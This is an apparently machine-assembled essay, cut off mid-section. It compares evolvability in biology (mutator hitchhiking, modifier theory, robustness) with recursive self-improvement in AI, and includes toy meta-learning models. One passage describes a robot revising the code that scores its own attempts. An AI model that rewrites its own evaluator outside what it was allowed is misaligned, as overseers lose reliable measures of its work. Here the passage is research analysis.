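# Can selection on an AI system's learning process raise its own rate of improvement?

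## What it means for an improving system to get better at improving

In biology, evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. In artificial intelligence (AI), recursive self-improvement is a process in which retained improvements help produce the next ones. Both ideas concern the ability to improve. Selection makes bacteria better at surviving an antibiotic, and repeated testing and revision make a program better at passing a test. It is much less clear that either process also makes the bacteria or the program better at finding the next improvement. Biologists have debated this question about evolution since at least the 1990s. It matters in practice to AI developers because AI systems now write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them.

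### Selection, fitness and lineages

Wolves differ in leg length. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and rear more pups, and the pups tend to inherit the long legs. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives this example from Darwin, along with the three conditions to which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Variation that meets the last condition is called heritable. A limp from an old injury slows a wolf but isn't heritable, because the wolf's pups will not limp. None of the conditions requires genes, and theorists have applied the same reasoning to immune cells and to the spread of cultural habits. Competing computer programs can meet the conditions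 too.

Palmer and Feldman (2012), in *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, start with the standard definition of fitness, which is the factor by which a genotype is expected to multiply its copies in a single generation. They then extend the measure to a whole lineage, meaning a founder or founding population and all its descendants, over any number of generations.

Which lineage is fittest depends on how many generations are counted, as one of their computer models shows. Seven lineages differ only in how often one gene mutates, from once in a hundred copies per generation down to once in a hundred million. All seven begin with the wrong version of the gene for their surroundings, and the right version would give them a 10% advantage. The fastest-mutating lineage reaches the right version first and dominates by generation 100. But it also keeps mutating back to the wrong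 version, so the lineage that mutates once in a thousand copies overtakes it and peaks around generation 1,000, then loses the lead to the next slower lineage, and so on.

### Evolvability now and evolvability later

Over a few generations, a population's response to selection depends mostly on heritable differences that its members already have. A dog breeder works with this kind of evolvability and can only choose among the puppies in the litter. For traits of body form, Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolvability* a median change of 0.23% per generation across 1,665 estimates, when selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness itself. At that rate, a trait takes about 300 generations to double.

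Over longer periods, evolution depends on the variation that an organism's development could generate, whether or not any of it exists yet. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long the neck, while birds differ widely in the number. One proposed explanation is that mutations which change the count in mammals also do damage elsewhere in the body. If that is right, a mammal species can have plenty of variation in neck length today and still have almost no way to produce a healthy animal with nine neck vertebrae. In the interview *Beyond Darwin* (2013), the cell biologist Marc Kirschner says that random changes to a mechanical device either do nothing or break it, whereas organisms often survive such changes, so variation can build up. Random edits to ordinary software work about as badly as random changes to a machine.

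Biologists disagree about what counts as evolvability. Kirschner and John Gerhart include all heritable variation in an organism's traits, whether or not it is useful. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996), which draws on evolutionary computing as well as biology, uses the term for the ability to produce adaptive variants. This usage suits the present question better, since a system that produces useless variants is not improving. But Palmer and Feldman point out that counting only useful variants leaves out the harmful ones, which can make a lineage fail. In their model, the fastest mutator finds the right gene first but still loses. Biologists also dispute whether evolvability is itself an adaptation or a by-product of other adaptations, and Andreas Wagner (2022) found little relevant experimental evidence on this question.

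### From Good's argument to a test

I. J. Good (1965) made the AI version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

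In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructed this argument premise by premise and identified the assumption it depends on most, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. It could also fail through diminishing returns. If a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the increases never stop, but they compound to a total gain of only about 21%.

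Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds the thesis plausible because fairly small differences in design ability among people lead to huge differences in what they design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, and the average person designs nothing comparable. This is suggestive, but it compares people of different ability at one moment, so it provides little evidence about whether later improvements are harder to make than earlier ones.

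The improving system in Good's argument can be more than one machine rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware can together form the improvement loop. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky tied the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s to gains in the capacity to improve, as opposed to gains on tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest form in the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

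Today's systems mostly test their changes instead of proving that they help, so researchers now ask a more practical question about them. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next one. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly writes, tests and keeps programs, does not meet this standard, because the programs get better while the rules for proposing and judging them stay largely the same. An agent that rewrites its own code, and then runs the rewritten code to make the next rewrite, at least partly meets it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction in robotics. A robot improves when it learns a better grip from its failures. It also changes how it learns if it revises the code that scores its attempts and trains its next grip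 on the new scores.

A changed procedure may be worse than the original. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for two comparisons of the improver, the part of a system that proposes changes to the system rather than doing its tasks. First, the revised improver must teach matched learners better than its earlier version did. Second, it must help produce its own next improvement. A revision that draws on its newly acquired knowledge must outperform both the existing improver and a revision made with that knowledge frozen. The frozen comparison is the valuable part because, without it, a lucky one-off upgrade looks the same as recursion.

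### What corresponds to what

Naming the parts of AI development makes it easier to compare with biology. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) divides an AI agent into a model and a harness, the code around the model that controls its search, memory, tools and checking. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) divides the improvement loop into an updater that generates candidate changes, an evaluator that guides the choice among them, and an environment that supplies experience.

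| In biology | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Genome: the inherited instructions | Whatever passes to the next version: model weights, harness code, stored memory |
| Mutation: a heritable change to the instructions | A proposed change to the weights, code or training data |
| Modifier: a gene that changes how new variation arises | Code or weights in the improver |
| Generation: one round of reproduction | One full turn of proposing, testing and keeping |
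| Population: the individuals that compete | The candidate versions on trial, plus any archive of earlier ones |
| Selection: unequal survival and reproduction | The evaluator's scores and the rule for what to keep |

The match is only partial, not least because a developer can aim a change at a known fault, whereas mutation is undirected, but the two senses of evolvability still carry over. The candidates a developer already has are like the existing variation in a population, and the improver's ability to come up with good new candidates is like the capacity to generate variation later. A high score is weak evidence of that ability. Liu and colleagues cite work on the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a search method for self-modifying agents, in which agents' current scores could diverge from how well their descendants did. Palmer and Feldman raised the same problem with fitness, where the ranking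 depends on how far ahead one looks.

### Level, rate and a rate that keeps rising

"Getting better at getting better" can mean that performance is higher, that performance is rising faster than before, or that the rate of improvement keeps increasing. A small calculation comparing three systems with a baseline shows how much these meanings differ. The baseline system starts at 0 and gains 1 point in each generation.

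| Gain per generation | Total after 5 | Total after 50 | Gain in generation 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Doubled once, at the start, to 2 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Starts at 1 and grows 10% a generation | 6.1 | about 1,164 | about 107 |
| 1/n in generation n | 2.3 | about 4.5 | 0.02 |

All four systems reach a higher level. Doubling the rate once improves a system's ability to improve and adds 50 points here, but it doesn't lead to further increases in the rate. Only the system whose rate grows 10% a generation shows *compounding*, which means that the rate of improvement rises because of earlier improvements, with outside inputs held fixed.

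The system that gains 1/n shows *saturation*, which means improvement that continues at an ever lower rate or approaches a ceiling. Its total has no ceiling, but would take more than 12,000 generations to reach 10. *Stalling* is improvement that stops. A system that gained 1 point a generation for 20 generations and then nothing would have stalled at 20, above the saturating system's 4.5. A system may stall because no better variant is within reach, or because its evaluator fails to detect the better variants that appear.

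These patterns are hard to tell apart early on. The system with the single doubling stays ahead of the compounding one through generation 14, and experiments on AI systems are often shorter than that. Liu and colleagues report one such experiment on MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises its own policies for updating its data, harness and model. From the same starting point and with the same budget, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, and the unrevised one gained 4.9. Over five rounds, the revised improver gained 26.2 points in total and the unrevised one gained 20.7. The gain per round fell over time for both, so on this evidence the revised system improved faster, but its gains did not compound.

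Whether a system is getting better at improving can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Similarly, on a benchmark with a maximum score, gains shrink near the maximum even if the underlying ability is improving as fast as before.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) says a system shows "positive recursive gain" when it contributes to a successor that needs less work for a comparable next step than the system did, or that makes a bigger step with the same resources. The successor's step has to be measured from its producer's level, so reaching an old score with less work is not enough. Sunehag also shows that the work required for an improvement of fixed size cannot keep falling indefinitely. If it starts at 100 steps, it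 can fall at most 99 times, so a longer run of gains has to bring larger improvements or draw on more outside information. Positive recursive gain is a cleaner test than a rising score, but it still requires a judgment about which improvements are comparable.

Counting work also shows why compounding requires fixed outside inputs. Progress can speed up in calendar time if enough people and computers are added, even while each improvement takes more work than the last. Sunehag points to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found this combination of rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries. Which inputs count as outside depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole AI research system as the thing that improves, so experiments that AI agents run for their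 successors are inside it. If the boundary encloses a single agent, other agents' work is an outside input.

Progress per year also depends on generation time, the time one full turn of the feedback loop takes. Halving it doubles yearly progress if the gain per generation stays the same. Chalmers describes an extreme case, the "speed explosion", in which AI systems design faster processors and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and without physical limits all the doublings would fit within four years. Generation time has a milder effect in evolution. If two variants leave the same number of offspring on average but one breeds twice as fast, the population still evolves.

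## Population-genetic theory of selection for evolvability

Natural selection works through births and deaths in the present, but any benefit from evolvability comes in later generations. This delay is one reason biologists dispute whether evolvability is an adaptation or a by-product. Draghi and Wagner (2008) called direct selection for evolvability a controversial hypothesis, and it remains one. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread through populations, can show how such selection would work and in which populations it would be strong enough to matter, but it can't reconstruct what happened in the past.

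### Evolvability as a by-product

Selection cannot favour a gene for benefits that it will bring only in the future. Suppose a bacterium carries a gene that will help its descendants adapt to an antibiotic 500 generations from now but does not help the cell reproduce today. If the gene also slows growth by 1%, its share of the population will shrink about 150-fold before the antibiotic arrives. Critics of adaptive explanations, including Sniegowski and Murphy (2006) and Lynch (2007), therefore expect evolvability to be mostly a by-product.

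The geneticist Michael Lynch adds another objection, summarised by Pélabon and colleagues, based on a limit called the drift barrier. Chance decides the fate of any gene variant whose advantage is smaller than roughly 1 divided by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random fluctuation. Multicellular organisms typically have long-term effective population sizes below 10,000, so selection can't reliably favour an advantage of 1 in 100,000, and most effects of genome organisation on fitness may be about that weak. The drift barrier applies even to a gene whose benefits are immediate.

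Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, propose an explanation for evolvability that requires no pressure to adapt. Lineages that readily produce new forms drift through the range of possible forms faster than other lineages, so many existing forms will be evolvable. Evolvable organisms are also more likely to found populations in unoccupied niches, and those populations then grow. However, the argument assumes that evolvability is heritable, which selection for it also requires.

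Selection on an ordinary trait can also change evolvability as a side effect. Pélabon and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of crosses between small and large animals, in which genes that increased size tended to weaken each other's effects. The median estimate implied that the evolvability of size would halve between the small parental line and the large one. Selection for large bodies would then make further increases in size harder to evolve.

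### Evolvability as an adaptation

Wagner and Altenberg began their case for the other side with R. M. Friedberg's failed attempt in 1959 to evolve working computer programs by mutating their code and keeping the better ones. The mutations effectively randomised what the programs did. In 1992 John Koza succeeded by having programs exchange whole branches of their structure. Both relied on variation and selection, but Koza's way of representing a program allowed some of the changes to be improvements. Mutation and selection therefore don't guarantee evolvability, so its presence in organisms needs an explanation.

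Wagner and Altenberg looked for an explanation of evolvability in the genotype–phenotype map, the set of rules by which genetic differences become differences in the body. In fruit flies, researchers made extra eyes grow on wings and legs by activating a single gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong place. Each extra eye had a cornea, pigment and light receptors in working order. The eye is a module in the fly's genotype–phenotype map, so a mutation can change where an eye forms without disrupting its structure. The map is also under genetic control, so evolvability can itself evolve. Mutant animals often vary more than normal ones, and selective breeding has made traits more or less sensitive to genetic differences.

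Kirschner and Gerhart focus more on what makes mutations survivable. *Biological Evolvability* quotes their 1998 definition of evolvability, which requires a capacity to make mutations less lethal and to reduce the number of mutations needed to produce a new trait. In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (2007), they attribute much of this capacity to core processes that evolution has conserved. For instance, when a mutation lengthens a limb bone, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so one mutation can produce a working, longer limb.

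None of this shows that selection favoured these features *because* they made organisms evolvable. Muscles that grow to fit a bone also benefit the animal itself, by helping it recover from injury or poor nutrition. Wagner and Altenberg conceded in 1996 that biologists knew too little to judge the models of how modularity arose. The argument from genetic control shows that selection could have acted on these features, but little more.

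Defenders of adaptation have two answers to the objection about foresight. One is lineage selection, in which whole lines of descent survive, die out and replace one another. In discussing it, Pélabon and colleagues cite Richard Dawkins's 1988 work and describe a possible case in the nightshade family. Species that cannot fertilise themselves, and so must mix their genes with those of other plants, split into new species less often than self-fertilising ones, but they also go extinct less often and on balance have diversified more. However, lineages turn over far more slowly than individuals, so selection within a species may eliminate a trait that lowers individual fitness before lineage selection has any effect.

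The experimental evidence is also disputed. Pélabon and colleagues know of no study that convincingly separates selection for evolvability from changes in evolvability that accompany selection on something else, but *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats a recent bacterial experiment as proof that evolvability is not just a by-product. The other answer to the foresight objection comes from modifier theory and works within a single population.

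### How a modifier spreads

A modifier changes how new variation arises and may have no direct effect on its carrier. Most of the theory concerns mutators, organisms that mutate faster than normal across the whole genome, usually because a mutation has broken a DNA repair gene. *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations* (2008) mentions mutators with mutation rates around 100 times normal that have reached high frequencies in natural and laboratory populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

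Suppose a DNA repair gene breaks in one bacterium without changing how fast the cell divides. Its descendants, called mutators, accumulate extra mutations. Far more of these are harmful than helpful, so parts of the lineage die out and the whole lineage falls behind. Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, show that harmful mutations which selection quickly removes reduce a mutator's growth rate by an amount equal to the increase in the rate at which they occur. In one of their simulated examples, the normal rate is 4 harmful mutations per 10,000 individuals per generation. A mutator with 100 times that rate would lose about 4% of its growth per generation, as much as a typical beneficial mutation adds in that example.

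Occasionally, a descendant of the mutator acquires a beneficial mutation. Bacteria copy their whole genome when they divide, so every cell that inherits this mutation also inherits the broken repair gene, and the broken gene spreads as the beneficial mutation does. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. If the beneficial mutation reaches fixation, meaning every member of the population carries it, the whole population consists of mutators.

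This is second-order selection, which favours a trait because of what its carriers' descendants achieve rather than what the carriers achieve themselves. It requires no foresight, since the mutator spreads only after one of its mutations has proved beneficial.

Hitchhiking can greatly raise a mutator's chance of taking over a population. Suppose 1 bacterium in 10,000 is a mutator, with a mutation rate 100 times normal. Together the mutators supply about 1% (100/10,000) of the population's beneficial mutations. If each beneficial mutation is equally likely to be the next to sweep through the population, the next sweep has about a 1% chance of carrying a mutator with it. Without hitchhiking, a variant at that frequency would have only a 0.01% chance of taking over.

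If each sweep has a 1% chance of carrying a mutator, and mutators return to the same frequency after each sweep that doesn't carry one, the chance that at least one of 69 sweeps carries a mutator is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. A population that adapts for long enough in a new environment is therefore quite likely to end up with a high mutation rate, even though mutators were rare and supplied almost none of its adaptation until then.

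The example leaves out the mutator's fitness disadvantage. If the beneficial mutation raises fitness by 10% and the mutator lowers it by 4%, the net advantage is 6%. A new mutation's chance of surviving its first generations is roughly proportional to its net advantage, so a mutator wins about 0.6% of sweeps instead of 1%, and it takes about 115 sweeps to have an even chance of winning at least one. A beneficial mutation that raises fitness by less than 4% could not carry this mutator to fixation.

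Mutators also continue to produce harmful mutations after a beneficial mutation has spread. Once a population is well adapted, few beneficial mutations remain, and bacteria with working repair genes have the advantage. *Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators* (2017) reports that in the long-term *E. coli* experiment, mutators rose in three of twelve populations during rapid adaptation, and in one of the three the mutation rate fell again after adaptation had slowed. Under the reduction principle, a general result for populations at equilibrium, selection favours lower rates of mutation, migration and recombination.

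There are fewer general results for environments that keep changing. Baumdicker, Huss and Pfaffelhuber (2019), in *Modifiers of mutation rate in selectively fluctuating environments*, analysed a modifier that sets the mutation rate of one other gene while selection on that gene fluctuates rapidly. They note that such results depend strongly on the chosen parameters.

### Why recombination matters

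Hitchhiking works only while the modifier stays in the same genomes as the mutation it helped to create. Sexual reproduction separates them, because recombination shuffles the genes of two parents. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits the beneficial mutation from one parent has a 50% chance of also inheriting the modifier from that parent, so the association between them halves every generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth remains.

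The modifier therefore gains very little. If the beneficial mutation gives an advantage *s* each generation, the modifier's total benefit is *s*(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*s*, equal to two generations of that advantage. A mutation with a 10% advantage needs well over a hundred generations to take over a population of a million, so nearly all of its spread happens without the modifier. Recombination also separates the modifier from the harmful mutations it causes, so second-order selection is weaker both for and against the modifier.

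Genes close together on a chromosome separate less often. If recombination splits a pair once in a hundred generations, their association takes 69 generations to halve, and the modifier gets about a hundred generations' worth of benefit. Evolvability in a sexual species might therefore respond to selection if the modifier affects only nearby parts of the genome. Ferrare and Good expect some of their results for asexual populations to hold over such short stretches.

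Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, find the same pattern across a range of cases. A mutator in an asexual microbe stays permanently linked to the mutations it causes. Mutators in sexual organisms have not spread easily in the laboratory, even in new environments. In the extreme case, where offspring do not resemble their parents at all, a variant that increases variation almost never succeeds, because one bad generation can eliminate it while it is rare and a good generation brings no lasting gain.

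The strongest theory of selection for evolvability therefore applies to asexual microbes, while many of the striking examples, such as fly eyes and mammal necks, come from sexually reproducing animals with much smaller populations. For those animals, the by-product explanation starts out considerably more plausible.

### Competition between mutations

The hitchhiking example assumed that beneficial mutations sweep through the population one at a time. In a large population of microbes, several usually arise before the first has finished spreading. Without recombination, these mutations can't combine in one genome, so their lineages compete, which biologists call clonal interference. The leading lineage will be overtaken unless it acquires further beneficial mutations before it has taken over the population, so its capacity to produce them decides whether it wins.

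Ferrare and Good calculated how this changes a modifier's chance of fixation. Their basic model is an asexual population of *N* individuals in a constant environment, where beneficial mutations arise at rate *U* per individual per generation and all give the same advantage *s*. A new variant with no effect has a 1/*N* chance of fixation, so they express a modifier's chance as a multiple of 1/*N*.

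A modifier that raises the mutation rate from *U* to *U*′ becomes about (*U*′/*U*)ᵏ times as likely to fix, where *k* is the number of additional beneficial mutations a leading lineage needs to take over the population. The exponent is *k* because the modifier improves the lineage's odds at each of the *k* steps. When mutations sweep one at a time, the factor is *U*′/*U*, as in the hitchhiking example, where raising the mutation rate a hundredfold made fixation a hundred times as likely.

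A modifier can also raise the advantage of future beneficial mutations from *s* to *s*′. The leading term of the multiple is then *N*√(*sU*) raised to the power 1 − (*s*/*s*′)². In a population of 100 million where beneficial mutations give a 1% advantage and arise once per 100,000 individuals, *N*√(*sU*) is about 32,000 and *k* is about 3. For this population, the formulas give these rough values.

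| What the modifier does | Chance of fixation, one sweep at a time | Chance of fixation, with competing mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × neutral | 1 × neutral |
| Doubles the rate of beneficial mutations | 2 × neutral | about 8 × neutral |
| Makes beneficial mutations 20% more beneficial | 1.2 × neutral | about 24 × neutral |

Competition strengthens selection on modifiers that raise the mutation rate, but it strengthens selection on modifiers that improve future mutations far more. Ferrare and Good conclude that a fractional increase in the benefit of future mutations can make a modifier as likely to fix as an ordinary beneficial mutation, while the mutation rate would have to rise by orders of magnitude to have the same effect. Most work on second-order selection has studied mutation rates, which by their analysis is the weaker of the two effects.

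Large populations can favour a more evolvable variant even if it grows more slowly at first. When mutations sweep one at a time, such a variant will generally fail if its initial fitness disadvantage is larger than the benefit of one typical beneficial mutation. Ferrare and Good found that when mutations compete strongly, a variant with a disadvantage this large can still be more likely to fix than a neutral one, provided it improves future mutations enough.

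The same competition can also favour a dead-end variant, one whose descendants have no beneficial mutations available. Its immediate benefit lets it displace its rivals before their later mutations can catch up, and adaptation stops once it takes over. Such a variant fixes more often than a neutral one if its immediate benefit is greater than about 0.4 times the lead that the fittest individuals have over the average. If that lead is 3%, a benefit above about 1.2% is enough.

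Both results arise because a modifier's effect on mutations matters only until its lineage has taken over the population or died out, which typically takes a handful of mutations. Ferrare and Good simulated modifiers whose benefit disappeared after a set number of mutations. Modifiers whose benefit lasted for two or three mutations did nearly as well as those with a permanent benefit. Second-order selection can therefore favour evolvability over the next few improvements, but it is not affected by anything that happens after the lineage has taken over or died out.

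Competition also affects which mutations matter. In another simulated example, beneficial mutations varied widely in their fitness benefit, and those that typically fixed had about 8.5 times the average benefit. A modifier that added a few mutations of that size could be strongly favoured, while one that removed many smaller ones would be at almost no disadvantage. Ferrare and Good infer that a variant's evolvability depends on the population as well as its genome, since the same variant can be favoured in one population and not in another.

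Their mathematics covers asexual populations in a constant environment, so it leaves out modifiers whose benefits appear only after conditions change. Many biologists have such modifiers in mind when they talk about evolvability.

### Robustness

An organism is mutationally robust if its traits tend to stay the same when its genes mutate. In the short term, robustness often reduces evolvability, because selection cannot act on a mutation with no visible effect. Pélabon and colleagues note that robustness may increase evolvability over longer periods. Mutations that are harmless for now can build up in a robust population, and some may become useful after a change in the environment or in other genes.

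Some of the evidence comes from proteins. *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection* (Wagner, 2022) describes a reconstruction of a hormone receptor from more than 450 million years ago. The receptor switches genes on by binding to particular DNA sequences, and some of its descendants evolved to bind a different sequence. Eleven mutations outside the part that recognises the sequence had made the receptor's binding to DNA more robust and increased more than 20-fold the share of mutant receptors that could bind the new sequence.

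But robustness helps only if the hidden mutations put the population within one step of many different traits. If they all lead to the same few traits, the population gains almost nothing from the variation it has accumulated. Pélabon and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Mayer and Hansen in which equally reasonable assumptions about the genotype–phenotype map produced a negative relationship between robustness and evolvability.

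Andreas Wagner explains that second-order selection for robustness operates only when the population size *N* multiplied by μ, the rate of neutral mutations per genome per generation, exceeds 1. Below that threshold, a population doesn't contain several neutral mutations at once. If μ is 1 in 100,000, a population of 10,000 has a product of 0.1. Its members are nearly identical genetically most of the time, so robust and fragile variants are seldom exposed to mutations. A population of 10 million has a product of 100 and always contains many mutants, so fragile lineages keep losing members to mutations that robust lineages survive.

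A simple bound gives much the same condition. A variant that made every mutation harmless would save only the offspring that mutation would otherwise have damaged, so its advantage can't exceed the mutation rate. Selection can't reliably favour an advantage smaller than about 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size, so the mutation rate times *N* has to be greater than about 1. Some viruses and microbes meet this condition, but many plants and animals don't.

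It also matters whether small genetic changes can turn a fragile system into a robust one. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, studied this in a model of genes that switch one another on and off. They called a network viable if it settled into a required pattern of gene activity, and measured its robustness as the share of single changes that left it viable. Among networks of 20 genes, the least robust stayed viable after 0.3% of these changes and the most robust after 98%.

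Viable networks were connected to one another even though they were extremely rare, making up fewer than one in 100 million in one set of 20-gene networks. In a set of five-gene networks, 37,338 out of about 63 million were viable, and a random walk that changed one interaction at a time and stayed within the viable set visited all of them. A population could therefore move gradually from fragile networks to robust ones, though whether selection would drive that change still depends on *N*μ.

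Robustness can also spread more directly. A mutation that makes a protein more stable lets more copies fold properly, which may benefit the cell immediately. The added stability also lets the protein tolerate later mutations, some of which give it new abilities. Andreas Wagner argues that such mutations overcome the weakness of second-order selection, because selection for the immediate benefit also raises evolvability. An experiment on fluorescent proteins supports this idea.

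Duplicated genes may work the same way. Many enzymes catalyse a useful side reaction too slowly for it to matter to the cell. Extra copies of the gene produce enough enzyme for the side reaction to benefit the cell, so selection favours the duplicates. The spare copies can then accumulate mutations that improve the side reaction while another copy keeps doing the original job. The increase in evolvability is partly a by-product of this process, but it is also partly an adaptation if more evolvable lineages do better later on. This mixed explanation is probably more accurate than either one alone, but it is harder to test because biologists would have to measure how much each effect contributed.

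### Modifiers as regulators of noise

Weinreich and colleagues propose a broader class of modifiers, genes that control how much offspring differ at random from their parents. The class includes genes that affect mutation rate, recombination, chemical marks on DNA or the division of a cell's contents between its daughters. The researchers call this random variation reproductive noise and ask how much of it selection would favour.

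Their model follows a single trait, such as body temperature, with one best value. Fitness falls with the square of the distance from that value. Each offspring's trait varies randomly around an expected value, with standard deviation σ. This noise reduces average fitness by σ², however far the expected value is from the best one. An organism already at the best value can only lose from noise, but for one further away, some random changes are improvements, and more noise makes bigger improvements possible.

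For an organism 2 units from the best value, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.4 increases the average loss 64-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.16. The average gain among offspring that improve grows only about sevenfold, from 0.16 to 1.12, and no amount of noise could raise it above about 2.7. The gains still matter, because improved offspring multiply while damaged ones disappear. But as noise increases, the loss grows faster and faster while the gain levels off, so Weinreich and colleagues expect selection to favour an intermediate amount of noise.

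That amount should be larger when the environment changes quickly in one direction, because the population then lags further behind the best trait value. It should also be larger when the noise gene stays associated for longer with the traits it produces, for the same reasons as with recombination.

Population size alone can determine whether selection favours a given mutator. In a population at the best value, selection always favours less noise, and it does so more effectively in larger populations. In a population that is still adapting, the direction of selection can reverse as size increases. Harmful changes are common, so in a population of moderate size selection acts mainly against noisy variants. Above some critical size, a noisy lineage produces rare improvements often enough for selection to favour it. Biologists call this reversal sign inversion and have observed it in several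 systems.

Weinreich and colleagues also use the argument to answer the objection that selection for evolvability requires foresight. A noise gene produces good and bad variants without regard to what the population will need. It becomes more common if the good ones have recently outweighed the bad ones, and rarer otherwise. This is a convincing reply to the claim that selection for evolvability is impossible in principle. However, it doesn't answer Lynch's objection about small populations, and it applies only to variants that prove useful before their association with the gene breaks down.

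The model is deliberately simple, and Weinreich and colleagues have not yet calculated the best level of noise. Whether real harms accelerate and real benefits level off as they do in the model is, for them, an open empirical question. The model also concerns the amount of variation, whereas Wagner and Altenberg were mainly interested in the kind. A fly whose eye is a module may produce no more mutants than other flies, but it has an advantage because a mutation affecting its eye is less likely to ruin its wing.

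## Mathematical models of learners that change how they learn

Meta-learning systems improve at learning as well as at their tasks. Usually, an inner loop trains a model on a task, and an outer loop adjusts the training settings so that the next run of the inner loop goes better. Each adjustment requires at least one run of the inner loop, so the method takes a lot of computation, and adding a third loop to improve the second would take far more. Natural selection has no outer loop, but mutator theory suggests that it can still improve the way organisms vary. If so, a plain evolutionary algorithm might achieve meta-learning with almost no extra computation.

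### Numeric Fitness World

Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, tested this idea in a toy world where a genome is just two numbers, X and R. X is the genome's fitness. R sets the size of the random changes in its offspring:

X of child = X of parent + 1.05ᴿ × random draw

R of child = R of parent + random draw

The draws come from a normal distribution and are as likely to be negative as positive. Adding 14 to R roughly doubles the size of the changes in X. R doesn't affect the fitness of the genome that carries it, so it is a pure modifier.

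Frans and Witkowski compared three ways of choosing survivors, each with 1,000 offspring per generation. In the population version, low-ranking genomes lost their share of the population faster than high-ranking ones, but many lineages survived at once. In the greedy version, only the fittest genome survived and produced all 1,000 offspring. In the third version, every genome had the same rank, so there was no selection. R rose steadily in the population version and showed no trend in the other two. The greedy version had higher fitness at first, but the population version overtook it, with fitness rising roughly as the square of time.

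The difference arises because a child's X depends on its *parent's* R. In the greedy version, all 1,000 siblings have the same parent and therefore the same typical step size, and the winner's own R is a matter of chance. The best of 1,000 offspring is typically about 3.2 step sizes above its parent, so doubling the step doubles the gain. When several parents compete, the highest-scoring children therefore come mostly from parents with large steps, and they inherit a similar R. Mutators spread in bacteria through the same kind of hitchhiking.

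Selection can also shape how far offspring land from their parent. In a second world, fitness was zero except on evenly spaced squares, which stayed in place while their values changed every ten generations. Each genome carried 16 numbers that set how likely its offspring were to land at various distances. The population evolved to leave many offspring at the parent's position and send others 9 or 10 units away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. These genomes also did well in a harder world where only a tenth of the squares were valuable.

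*Evolutionary Connectionism* examines whether evolution can prepare organisms for new environments or only for the range of past ones. The example of the squares suggests that it can if the new environments share a structure with the old ones. A genome that has evolved to jump 9 or 10 units would presumably do badly if the squares moved further apart.

The results were less favorable in a test with a simulated robot arm, where population-evolved genomes had better average fitness than genomes evolved from scratch but a worse best score. After 50 generations on a new goal, the averages were −2.97 and −9.98 respectively (zero would be perfect), and the best scores were −2.96 and −2.24. The population had evolved to mutate cautiously, which protects the average but makes the best result somewhat worse. A developer who needs only one good version might prefer to start from scratch.

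### Learning to learn to learn

R changes how X varies, but nothing in Numeric Fitness World changes how R varies. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, added further levels. Their genome is a list of numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, where x₀ is the fitness and the others are meta-parameters. Each generation changes them as follows:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + xᵢ₊₁(t) + noise, for every i below n

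xₙ(t + 1) = xₙ(t) + noise

x₀ is like a car's position, x₁ like its speed and x₂ like its acceleration. A positive x₁ moves all offspring upwards, whereas R only widens their spread.

In a self-referential version, xₙ is also added to itself, so it doubles every generation apart from the noise. The table shows how the parameters change under these rules without noise or selection, if the highest parameter starts at 1 and the others at 0.

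| Highest parameter | Fitness after 10 generations | Fitness after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, constant | 10 | 100 |
| x₂, constant | 45 | 4,950 |
| x₃, constant | 120 | 161,700 |
| x₁, doubling | 1,023 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

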